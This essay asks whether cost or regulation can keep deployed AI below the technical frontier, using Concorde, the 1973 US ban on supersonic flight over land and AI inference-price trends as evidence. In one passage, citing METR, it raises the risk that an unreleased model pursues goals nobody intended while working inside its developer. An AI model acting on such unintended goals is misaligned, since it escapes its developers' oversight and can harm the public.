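# Whether Regulation and Economics Can Hold Deployed AI Below the Technical Frontier

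## What it means to hold deployed AI below the technical frontier

People do not always use the most capable machine that engineers can build. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound for roughly a quarter of a century before its operators retired it. Today's airliners cruise at around 900 kilometres an hour, slightly slower than the Boeing 707 of the 1950s. Engineers could still build faster aircraft, but such aircraft cost too much, made too much noise and saved too little time for most people to want them.

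Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) might keep building stronger systems while hospitals, companies and households use weaker ones for decades. This could happen because the strongest systems cost too much to run, because governments forbid their sale, or because their makers choose not to release them. To judge how likely this is, we need to define what counts as the best system and what counts as using it.

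### The frontier, deployed AI and the gap between them

The technical frontier is the most capable AI system that anyone has built at a given time, whether or not its maker has released it. Deployed AI is AI that people or organisations outside the developer can use. It covers public chatbots, models companies offer only to approved customers, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

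Internal use is a developer's use of its own unreleased models, especially for AI research. In *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), the safety research organisation Apollo Research defines "internal deployment" as access or use exclusively within the company that developed the model. "Internal use" is the clearer term because it reserves "deployed" for systems that outsiders can reach.

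A cap is any limit, from cost, law or choice, that keeps deployed capability below the technical frontier. The deployment gap is the distance between the two, measured in months of progress or points on an index. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps its own version. In August 2026 it disclosed a "Model 2", for internal use only, that scored 1.5 points above its Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz converted this into about a month of progress and guessed that the true lead was larger, because Anthropic had described a noticeable improvement for its own work. An average over many tests can understate a lead in the few tasks that matter most to a developer.

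The gap between deployed AI and the frontier can also exist within a single model. Safeguards, the filters and training that make a released model refuse or redirect certain requests, can leave customers able to do less with the model than the developer's own staff can.

The gap between deployed AI and the technical frontier can be a delay or a ceiling. If every new model reached customers exactly six months after its developer finished it, deployed AI would always trail the frontier but would improve just as fast. Airliners have faced something closer to a ceiling, since their cruising speed has hardly changed in sixty years. A steady delay gives people time to test and prepare, but only a ceiling would keep a given capability out of general use. Either limit may create an overhang, which is unused potential that builds up while a technology is held back and that developers can release quickly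 once the limit ends.

### Slowing the frontier, restricting release, restricting uses

Public debate often runs together three policies that act on different things.

Slowing the frontier means building stronger systems less quickly. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. In late November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Its current products stayed on sale, as Rojas noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a more systematic approach. As Jared Kaplan of Anthropic describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each laboratory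 would adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. None of these measures creates a deployment gap, because if the frontier stood still while companies kept releasing the systems they had, deployed AI would catch up.

Restricting release keeps outsiders from using the most capable models without limiting how capable those models become. In June 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory tests of advanced models for risks such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, and for government power to block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a block widens the gap between deployed AI and the frontier for as long as the developer keeps improving the blocked model.

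Holding deployed AI below the frontier also leaves a good deal of danger in place. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before release suit cars and toys, where most of the risk falls on the buyer. A powerful AI model can harm the public before it has any customers. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended while it works inside the company. A company can end misuse by customers by withdrawing the product, and internal misuse by stopping internal use, but the risk of theft remains for as long as it holds the model's parameters. METR still regards tests before release as probably necessary, but not as enough. An Anthropic spokesperson has since said much the same, telling Madison Mills of Axios that "keeping a model internal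 doesn't make it safe" in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026).

Restricting particular uses is narrower still. A legislature might forbid chatbots to act as therapists but let the same model write software for anyone who pays. The gap then varies by use, and the public may have frontier AI for programming but none for therapy. Someone who reports that "AI is being held back" could mean any of these policies, and evidence that one of them works is weak evidence that the others do.

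### The condition for deployment

A simple inequality describes when a capability reaches the market. A company sells it when

V > R + C + L

and no rule forbids the sale. V is the value of the capability to buyers. R is the running cost, mainly computing. C is the compliance cost: licences, tests, audits and paperwork. L is the expected liability, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by the damages the company would then owe.

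An imaginary service checks a million building plans a year for structural faults. Architects will pay up to $10 a plan. Computing costs $4 a plan, and a licence costs $2 million a year, or $2 a plan. The service misses a fault in one plan out of ten thousand, and the company owes $10,000 for each miss, which adds an average of $1 a plan. The total cost is $7 a plan, so the company can sell at a profit, but any one of five changes would prevent that.

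| Change | V | R | C | L | R + C + L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $4 | $2 | $1 | $7 | Sold |
| A cheaper, older model does nearly as well | $6 | $4 | $2 | $1 | $7 | Not sold |
| Each check needs twice the computing | $10 | $8 | $2 | $1 | $11 | Not sold |
| The licence rises to $6 million a year | $10 | $4 | $6 | $1 | $11 | Not sold |
| Damages rise to $50,000 a fault | $10 | $4 | $2 | $5 | $11 | Not sold |
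| The law reserves the task for human engineers | $10 | $4 | $2 | $1 | $7 | Not sold |

A model's value depends on the alternatives, so a stronger model can fail in the market because buyers already have something adequate. The effect of a licence's cost depends on volume. Spread over three million plans instead of one million, the $6 million licence again comes to $2 a plan, and the service returns to the market. Fixed compliance costs that would make a niche product unviable may have little effect on one with hundreds of millions of users.

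The inequality is a simplification. Buyers differ, and a product may be worth selling to a wealthy few, as Concorde's seats were. Companies sometimes sell at a loss to win customers. The inequality omits development costs because the developer has already spent that money, though the prospect of never recovering such costs can stop it from building the next model. A developer may also withhold a product that would be profitable, which has the same effect as a prohibition except that the developer can lift it at any time.

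A company counts harm to other people in this calculation only as far as the law makes it pay for that harm, so the design of liability rules matters a great deal to a cap. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from claims for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a company bears both compliance costs (C) and liability (L). A law that offered immunity in return for compliance would raise C and lower L. If L fell by more than C rose, companies would release products they would otherwise have kept off the market.

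The limits that hold deployed AI below the technical frontier mostly do not apply to internal use. A laboratory that uses its own model for research does not need a buyer, and rules about sale do not cover that use.

### The aviation parallel and its critics

The comparison with airliners comes from Maciej Ceglowski's talk *Web Design: The First 100 Years* (Idle Words, 2014). In the 1960s Boeing assigned its best engineers to the 2707, an airliner meant to fly at almost three times the speed of sound. What Ceglowski calls the company's B team worked on the 747, a stopgap meant to carry passengers until the supersonic fleet arrived and freight after that. Airliners had gone from 170 kilometres an hour in the 1920s to nearly 1,000 in the 1950s, so engineers had good reason to expect them to keep getting faster. Yet the 787, Boeing's most advanced airliner in 2014, had the same basic shape as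 the 707 and flew more slowly.

Ceglowski gives three reasons. Returns diminished, since each gain in speed required exotic materials and much more fuel. Supersonic aircraft harmed people who were not aboard, through sonic booms and damage to the ozone layer. And the existing jets were "good enough", since few travellers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. In terms of the inequality, R rose steeply, harm to bystanders brought political resistance, and V hardly grew. Ceglowski saw the same pattern in computer chips, whose makers had stopped pursuing higher clock speeds around 2005 because of the heat, and predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014.

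In the talk, Ceglowski ridiculed fears of advanced AI, arguing that the state of the art was a simulated worm with 302 neurons and that serious researchers described progress as slow and linear. Twelve years later, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. This mistake doesn't undermine his account of why progress in aircraft levelled off, but it suggests how hard it is to tell, during a period of growth, where "good enough" will lie.

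Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts reached a similar expectation by looking at regulation. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) argues against the view that stopping AI for long would require a global police state or end in ruin. The writer Scott Alexander, for example, put the chance of death or severe decline within a century without AI above 50 percent. Heninger points to nuclear power in the United States, where by this account regulators tightened the rules until new plants were no longer profitable, while the rest of the economy kept growing. The essay's other cases include geoengineering, the genetic modification of humans, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Heninger calls it normal for a "scary-sounding technology" to meet rules that only ever tighten, and for progress in it to stop.

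Heninger concedes that most technologies face no ban, that effective bans take concerted effort, and that most of the pauses on record have lasted about fifty years. AI research is also easier to do remotely, finished systems travel easily as software, and powerful AI might greatly enrich whoever adopts it. Part of the reply was that regulators could monitor the hardware, because leading models needed so much of it. That reply is weaker now. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in both California's and New York's laws on frontier AI.

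Heninger writes that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation. Innovation clusters in a few cities, and a cluster that regulation crushes seldom reappears abroad, whereas copying a finished technology is far easier than developing one. This favours slowing the frontier, but it is less encouraging for a cap on deployed AI, which has to hold after somebody has built the stronger system.

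The best-known statement of the contrary expectation is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom presents in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). Bostrom conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic ..." will eventually be obtained. He likens research to pouring sand into a box. The way one pours determines where the first piles rise, but with enough pouring the box fills. The conjecture would be false if research in general continued but some possible technology stayed out of reach however long people worked on it, or people never developed one that they could have developed.

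This conflicts with Heninger's view less than it seems to. The conjecture has no date, so it allows for a fifty-year halt. Bostrom also says explicitly that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it, so the conjecture is consistent with the history of supersonic passenger flight, which engineers achieved and airlines gave up. The conjecture bears on a cap indirectly. If research continues, the frontier keeps moving away from what the public is allowed or can afford, the value of the withheld capability rises, and the overhang grows. The limit on airliner speed never faced that pressure, because the frontier of aircraft speed had also stopped moving, and the SR-71, a reconnaissance plane of the 1960s, still held the speed records when Ceglowski spoke.

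In December 2026, the leading AI laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic's best internal model scores 186.3 on the company's own version of the capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, and OpenAI has an unreleased model from November, 机器之心 reports. People at both companies have been debating whether to release future frontier models at all, according to Mills.

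## Cost, demand and the overland ban: why airliners stayed subsonic

Two limits have kept airline passengers below the speed of sound. Supersonic flight burns several times as much fuel per passenger, and since 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the United States aviation regulator, has barred civil aircraft from flying that fast over the country. Writers disagree about which limit mattered more, and the answer affects how the case applies to AI. If cost was decisive, too few people would pay for supersonic travel, so the case is weak evidence on whether a law can hold back something that many people want. If the ban was decisive, the case is stronger evidence, because one short regulation kept a useful technology off the market for half a century.

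### Why speed costs fuel

An aircraft creates pressure changes that travel through the air at the speed of sound. When it flies well below that speed, they travel ahead of it, and the air in its path begins to move aside before it arrives. Close to Mach 1, the speed of sound, they cannot get ahead, and they pile up into shock waves. Creating shock waves takes energy that the engines have to supply, and engineers call this extra resistance wave drag. It sets in before the aircraft reaches Mach 1, because air speeds up as it flows over the wing and some of it becomes supersonic first. Airliners cruise at about Mach 0.85, just below the speed at which wave drag climbs steeply.

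The shock waves persist at all speeds above Mach 1. Designers can weaken them with a slender fuselage and thin, sharply swept wings, but such wings lift poorly at takeoff and landing speeds, and a slender fuselage holds few seats. The lift-to-drag ratio is the weight the wings hold up divided by the drag the engines must overcome. It is about 17 for a Boeing 747 in cruise but was about 7 for Concorde at Mach 2, so Concorde needed nearly two and a half times as much thrust per tonne of aircraft.

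The Breguet range equation converts these ratios into fuel. For an aircraft in steady cruise,

distance = (speed ÷ fuel rate) × (lift ÷ drag) × ln(starting weight ÷ final weight)

The fuel rate is the kilograms of fuel the engines burn per hour for each kilogram of thrust, and ln is the natural logarithm. The starting weight is the final weight plus the weight of the fuel burned. With rounded figures for a flight of 5,600 kilometres, roughly the distance from London to New York, the equation gives the following results.

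| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | 2,120 km/h | 900 km/h |
| Fuel rate | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7 | 17 |
| Speed ÷ fuel rate × lift-to-drag ratio | 12,400 km | 25,500 km |
| Fuel burned, as a share of starting weight | 36% | 20% |
| Passengers and cargo, as a share of starting weight | 6% | 20% |
| Fuel burned per kilogram of passengers and cargo | 6 kg | 1 kg |

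Concorde's engines burned about twice as much fuel for a given thrust as those of a subsonic airliner, but the aircraft covered more than twice the distance each hour, so the two roughly cancelled out. Nearly all of the fuel penalty came from its lower lift-to-drag ratio. The fuel weighed so much that the aircraft could carry little else. If Concorde's range had been 2 percent shorter, it could not have crossed the Atlantic.

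The calculation treats the whole trip as cruise and ignores fuel reserves, so it underestimates fuel use for both aircraft. The underestimate is larger for Concorde, which used afterburners to take off and to accelerate through Mach 1. Better engines and materials have since helped subsonic aircraft at least as much as they would help a new Concorde, so supersonic flight still carries a fuel penalty. The price of a given level of AI ability, by contrast, keeps falling.

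### What an hour saved would have to be worth

A supersonic seat meets the condition for deployment when the hours it saves are worth more to the passenger than the extra cost of providing the seat. Concorde could fly from London to New York in three hours, according to *FAA Takes First Step to Scrap the Ban on Supersonic Flights* (Novak, 2026). A subsonic jet takes about six and a half hours, so Concorde saved about three and a half hours each way.

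Fuel is the easiest part of the extra cost to estimate. Concorde weighed about 185 tonnes at takeoff and had about 100 seats. By the equation, it burned 67 tonnes on the crossing, or 670 kilograms a seat. A 747 that takes off at 300 tonnes with 400 seats burns 59 tonnes, or about 150 kilograms a seat. The ratio of Concorde's fuel use to the 747's is lower per seat than per tonne of payload because the 747 also carries freight. At an assumed fuel price of 80 cents a kilogram, the difference of 520 kilograms costs about $420 a seat each way, or $120 for each hour saved.

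Plenty of business travellers value an hour at more than that. But an average return ticket across the Atlantic cost more than $15,000 in 2016 dollars, according to *Make America Boom Again* (Dourado and Hammond, 2016), a study from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. A passenger saved about seven hours on the round trip. The cost of each hour saved depends on the ticket the passenger would otherwise have bought. The fares below for those alternative tickets are round assumptions.

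| Alternative subsonic return ticket | Extra fare for Concorde | Extra fare per hour saved |
|---|---|---|
| Economy, $1,000 | $14,000 | $2,000 |
| Business, $5,000 | $10,000 | $1,430 |
| First class, $10,000 | $5,000 | $710 |

Someone who earns $2,000 an hour makes about $4 million in a normal working year. An hour in business class is not lost even for that person, who can work or sleep on board, and a faster aircraft does not shorten the drive to the airport.

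At roughly today's prices, fuel therefore explains only a small part of what passengers paid. The rest covered maintenance, crew and the aircraft itself, all divided among a hundred seats, plus whatever margin an airline could earn from people who hardly noticed the price. Concorde spent most of its life on the ground, so it did not deliver the savings that supporters of supersonic travel had expected from an aircraft that could cross the ocean in half the time and make twice as many trips. Dourado and Hammond count a little over 240,000 flight hours and 81,000 flights in total. Across 14 aircraft and 27 years, each Concorde averaged less than two hours of flying a day, compared with the twelve common for a long-haul subsonic airliner.

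### Concorde and the American supersonic transport

A British government committee began to study supersonic airliners in 1956 and reported three years later that the world might buy between 150 and 500 of them. In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde together, expecting to spend £150–170 million. By 1973 the cost had risen about fivefold and British ministers had come to regret the project, but the agreement had the force of a treaty and no withdrawal clause. France wanted the aircraft for prestige and for the skills its industry would gain, whether or not it made money. Dourado and Hammond conclude that Concorde was not designed mainly to be commercially viable.

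The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, including prototypes and test aircraft. Fourteen entered airline service, seven with British Airways and seven with Air France, both state-owned at the time. No other airline bought one. Pan Am, which had reserved six in 1963, and TWA both gave up their options in January 1973. Within a year the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

British Airways did earn an operating profit from Concorde in later years, mainly from wealthy passengers on the London to New York route. V exceeded R there, but only because taxpayers had already covered the development cost and most of the price of the aircraft. No company could finance a successor on those terms. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and transatlantic business travel slumped after the attacks of September 2001. Both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003.

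The Tupolev Tu-144 did far worse. The Soviet Union built 16 of them, and according to Dourado and Hammond, the plane made 55 scheduled passenger flights in seven months before the authorities withdrew it from passenger service in June 1978, after a fatal crash on a test flight.

President John F. Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport in June 1963, immediately after Pan Am reserved Concordes. The FAA ran the programme and asked for an aircraft faster and larger than Concorde. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, who led a committee advising the next president on the project, thought that only profit could justify it and that it would make none. Boeing won the contract with the 2707, whose wings were designed to swing outwards for slow flight and back for fast flight, but later abandoned the mechanism because it was too heavy. Boeing had not finished a prototype when Congress cancelled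 the funding in 1971 (BNN Bloomberg, *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde*, 2026).

By then opponents were objecting to the noise and to possible damage to the ozone layer, as well as to the cost. Their evidence on noise came from the government's own experiments.

### The boom tests and the rule of 1973

As the shock waves from a supersonic aircraft spread, they merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail. People on the ground hear them as a crack or a clap of thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays above Mach 1. From Concorde's cruising height, it would be heard across a strip some 80 kilometres wide. One supersonic flight from New York to Los Angeles would expose about 300,000 square kilometres of the country to the noise in order to save a hundred passengers a few hours.

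Officials wanted to know whether people would get used to sonic booms. After test flights over St Louis in the early 1960s, 90 percent of the residents interviewed felt that the booms had interfered with them in some way, and 35 percent found them annoying. In a larger trial in Oklahoma City in 1964, military aircraft flew over the city at supersonic speed for six months, usually eight times a day on a fixed daytime schedule, and produced 1,253 booms. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed nearly 3,000 residents three times during the trial. In the last round, about a quarter said they could not learn to live with eight booms a day.

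Supporters of supersonic flight could point out that most residents of Oklahoma City thought they could adapt. But the flights took place in daytime, in a city where aviation was a large employer, and if a quarter of the people under the main air routes could not adapt, that would have been many millions of people. BNN Bloomberg describes the trial as a major catalyst for the end of supersonic travel over the United States.

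In March 1973 the FAA adopted a ban, first proposed in April 1970, on flying civil aircraft in the United States at a true Mach number greater than 1 without special authorisation. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes replacing the rule, explains why officials limited speed when their concern was noise. Nobody in 1973 could monitor or control booms reliably, and researchers had failed to identify a level of boom that the public would find acceptable. A speed limit avoided both problems. In 1978 the agency extended the protection to the coasts, where residents had been hearing booms from aircraft still out at sea. Since then, supersonic airliners flying to or from American airports have had to stay subsonic wherever their booms would reach American soil.

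Such a rule is easy to enforce. Speed is a single number that radar can measure, very few organisations own a supersonic civil aircraft, and an airline has to publish a timetable to sell tickets. Even faint booms can be traced. For a study published in 1980, government researchers set out microphones in New England and recorded small pressure changes from Concordes over the ocean. The FAA notes that they matched these changes to particular flights using airline schedules and radar tracks.

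The ban applies only to civil aircraft. Air forces continued to fly supersonic jets, so the government kept a capability that it denied to airlines. The FAA has issued only four special authorisations for civil supersonic flights, to Scaled Composites in 2003 for a spaceplane, to the business-jet maker Gulfstream in 2010, to the start-up Boom Supersonic in 2024 and to Hermeus, which is developing an uncrewed supersonic aircraft, in 2026. All were for research and testing in set areas. The FAA estimates that the paperwork for an authorisation costs the applicant about $111,000, which is trivial beside the price of an aircraft, but airlines could not have obtained authorisation to carry paying passengers. In practice the rule worked as a prohibition, and its effect on compliance cost (C) hardly mattered.

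### Which limit was binding

A limit is binding if removing it alone would change what happens. Dourado and Hammond argue that the ban was binding. They point out that there are nearly seven domestic passenger flights in the United States for every international one, so the rule closed most of the potential market. They also think it closed the part of the market where a new industry would naturally have begun. A small supersonic business jet needs only a few rich buyers, and its maker could use the profits and experience to build something larger and cheaper. But only a quarter of flights by small civil aircraft are over water, according to Gulfstream figures they cite. In one survey, business-jet operators mostly put their chance of buying a supersonic jet at zero if the ban stayed and at 50 percent if it were lifted.

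This is a good argument about business jets. Market studies collected by Dourado and Hammond forecast sales of 180 to 450 supersonic jets over ten years, or 400 to 600 over twenty. Some of these estimates may be optimistic, because they come from companies that hoped to build the aircraft, including Gulfstream and Aerion. But even a tenth of the lowest forecast would have exceeded Concorde's fourteen sales.

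The argument is much weaker for airliners, and Dourado and Hammond themselves call Concorde "an inevitable commercial failure". The ban never applied to the open ocean, so airlines could fly supersonically across most of the North Atlantic, one of the richest long-distance markets in the world. In 27 years only two carriers did, both state-backed. The same routes have remained open since Concorde retired in 2003, but no manufacturer has brought another supersonic airliner into service.

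The order of events also suggests that cost was an obstacle before the ban was. Congress stopped paying for the 2707 in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their Concorde options two months before the FAA adopted its rule. This evidence is not conclusive, because the agency had published its proposal in 1970 and everyone concerned could anticipate the rule. The Sonic Cruiser, a jet designed to fly at up to Mach 0.98 that Boeing offered airlines in 2001, is a cleaner test because it would have created no sonic boom and broken no rule. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills to saving an hour or so, and at the end of 2002 Boeing dropped the design in favour of the aircraft that became the 787.

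The best reply on behalf of Dourado and Hammond is that the ban also raised costs on ocean routes, by limiting how many aircraft were built. Aircraft makers learn by doing, and as a rule of thumb, each doubling of output cuts the labour needed per aircraft by about 20 percent. If access to overland routes had raised sales from 14 aircraft to 224, a figure within the range the British committee predicted, those four doublings would have cut labour per aircraft by nearly 60 percent. If every part of Concorde's extra fare except fuel had fallen by the same proportion, which is a generous assumption, a passenger who would otherwise have paid $5,000 for business class would have paid about $660 for each hour saved, instead of $1,430. That might have supported a larger fleet for the rich, but it would not have displaced the 747.

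So cost kept ordinary airline travel subsonic, and the overland ban probably did the same for business jets. Dourado and Hammond think several generations of supersonic business jets would eventually have led to a supersonic airliner that many people could afford. That remains uncertain, because the ban prevented the first generation from being built.

Boom Supersonic's planned Overture, the leading attempt to build a new supersonic airliner, may settle part of the dispute. It would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, and the company's *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) lists more than 600 profitable routes and 130 orders and pre-orders, from customers that include American Airlines, United Airlines and Japan Airlines. Boom's chief executive has argued that flights over water alone, where the ban is irrelevant, would support more than 1,000 aircraft. One Mile at Time's *Boom CEO Makes Business Case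 For Supersonic Travel (It's A Stretch)*, a travel blog article, objects that this figure assumes Overture would capture all business-class demand on overwater flights longer than two and a half hours, and that it seems to include routes beyond the aircraft's range. If Overture enters service, success over the oceans would disprove the view that supersonic airliners are inherently uneconomic, while failure there would again be because of cost.

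### The ban under revision

For most of its history the ban had few determined opponents, because hardly anyone had an aircraft to sell that it would have restricted. The FAA asked for information on future supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed noise limits for their takeoffs and landings in 1990, and withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. How long the ban lasted is therefore poor evidence that it could have withstood strong commercial demand. Once a well-funded company and a sympathetic president backed repeal, the government moved towards it fairly quickly.

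In January 2025 Boom's small demonstrator, the XB-1, exceeded Mach 1 for the first time. Its flights also demonstrated Mach cutoff, a technique that keeps the sonic boom from reaching the ground. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the surface than in the cold air at cruising height, which bends the shock wave upwards as it descends. If the aircraft flies only slightly faster than Mach 1, the shock wave turns back before it reaches the ground. The pilot or dispatcher has to choose the speed and height to suit the temperature and wind along the route.

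On 6 June 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the FAA to repeal the ban. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises government documents, the order gave the FAA 180 days, until early December 2025. The FAA announced its proposal on 30 June 2026, almost seven months late.

The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on pressure. Proposed section 91.817(a)(1) would let an aircraft exceed Mach 1 over the United States if its sonic boom raised the air pressure at the surface by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom measured about 1.9, or seventeen times as much. Operators would have to show the FAA, by measurement or modelling, that they could meet the limit and had a reliable way of staying within it. They would then need no permission for individual flights or routes.

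Aerospace America (2026), the magazine of the American aerospace engineers' institute, notes that the limit is based on pressure at ground level rather than decibels or human annoyance. The FAA derived it from the 1980 New England study and later NASA test flights, which showed that 0.11 was roughly the level at which people could no longer hear anything that sounded like a boom. The agency says it still lacks data on how loud a boom the public would tolerate, the same gap that led it to choose a speed limit in 1973. The new standard therefore permits supersonic flight only where there is effectively no boom.

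This makes the change smaller than it seems. In still air, Mach cutoff works only if the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound near the ground, about 1,225 kilometres an hour, which is roughly Mach 1.15 at cruising height. On the 4,000 kilometres between New York and Los Angeles, an airliner at that speed would save little more than an hour, and it would fly in the range where wave drag is especially severe. Flying at Concorde's speed, or Overture's planned Mach 1.7, would remain illegal over land unless designers found another way to keep the boom below the limit.

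NASA's experimental X-59 has a long, thin nose and a shape that keeps its shock waves from merging, so that people below should hear a soft thump. NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026) reports that the aircraft first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026. A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the speed and height at which NASA plans to fly it over towns and survey the residents (NASA, 2026). *NASA X-59 Reaches Mach 1.53 in First Year of Flight Testing* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that by late October the aircraft had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53, with tests of its sound still to come. The surveys could supply the figure that regulators have lacked since the Oklahoma City trial. Until then, the FAA's proposal makes no allowance for quieter booms above 0.11.

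The FAA published the proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the agency planned to propose a second rule, on takeoff and landing noise, later in the year and to finish both by mid-2027. Airliners need both rules, because the FAA cannot certify a new type without noise standards for airports. Congress has been considering its own bill, the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. An international standard for quiet supersonic cruising is not due until 2031. As of early December 2026, the FAA has not adopted a final rule, and the 1973 ban remains in force.

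No supersonic airliner is in service. The FAA forecasts that no operators will use the new rule in the first two years and that five will in the third. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October that Boom's Overture would miss its target date of 2029 (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). Boom first ran the core of its engine on 21 November. Its first product from that core will be a ground-based 42-megawatt turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres, with deliveries planned from the middle of 2027 (Ryan, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, 2026).

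## Whether cost can hold AI down

Computing costs are the closest thing in AI to Concorde's fuel penalty. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes computing time, which costs money. Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress by training models to reason at length before they answer and to work as agents, which complete long tasks in many steps. Both use far more tokens than a quick reply. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

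The best results still cost much more than nearly equal ones. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research tasks in June and July. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.790, and cost $89.90 a task on average. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50, so the extra 0.018 points cost over $73 a task. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, a task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with the Chinese model GLM. Some of this spending is waste. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive attempts at a given coding problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest, and that using more tokens did not make success more likely.

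Unlike the cost of flying at Mach 2, the price of any fixed level of AI ability falls quickly, but the price of the newest ability can still rise. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose three- to eighteenfold a year. Both can happen at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next small gain in score needs a hundred times as much of it, setting a record costs ten times more than before. The second trend is a rougher estimate because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

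### How long a price barrier lasts

Suppose a task costs p dollars today, buyers will pay v dollars for it, and the cost falls by a factor of k every year. After t years the task costs p ÷ k^t. The barrier ends when that figure has come down to v, which happens after

t = ln(p/v) / ln(k)

years. If a task costs $1,000 and buyers will pay $10, the cost has to fall a hundredfold. At k = 10 that takes two years, and at k = 3 it takes about 4.2 years. Because the formula uses logarithms, very high prices buy surprisingly little extra delay. A task that costs $100,000 today would reach $10 in four years at k = 10.

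In the condition for deployment, p is the running cost (R), and v is the buyer's value (V) minus compliance cost (C) and expected liability (L). Licences and lawsuits can therefore prolong a price barrier by lowering v, and so can a cheaper rival product. The upper limit on v is usually what a person would charge for the same work. An engineer who charges $100 an hour costs $800 a day, so $89.90 for a research task is not much of a barrier.

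### How fast the price falls

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report from Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. A summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), gives yearly declines of seven- to tenfold for games and puzzles and sixteen- to nineteenfold for mathematics. The cost falls faster when an ability is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years later. One explanation Roodman and Bye offer is that a company can charge a premium for an ability until competitors match it.

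In one of their cases, the price of the same exam performance fell 725-fold in less than 18 months. In early 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in advanced science, for about 30 cents a question. GPT-5.6 Luna later matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

Other researchers have found slower declines.

| Estimate | What it prices | Yearly factor k | Life of a hundredfold barrier |
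|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | A fixed benchmark score, cheapest model | 13 | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed benchmark score, most cost-efficient models | 5 to 10 | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens of constant quality, weighted by use | 3.45 | 3.7 years |
| Zhu | Tokens of constant quality, across models on sale | 1.67 | 9 years |

The third estimate comes from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which studied weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. After adjusting for capability, speed and other features, it found that prices fell 71 percent a year. The lowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Its central estimate is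 that prices fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but the confidence interval is so wide that a hundredfold barrier could last anywhere from 5 to 42 years.

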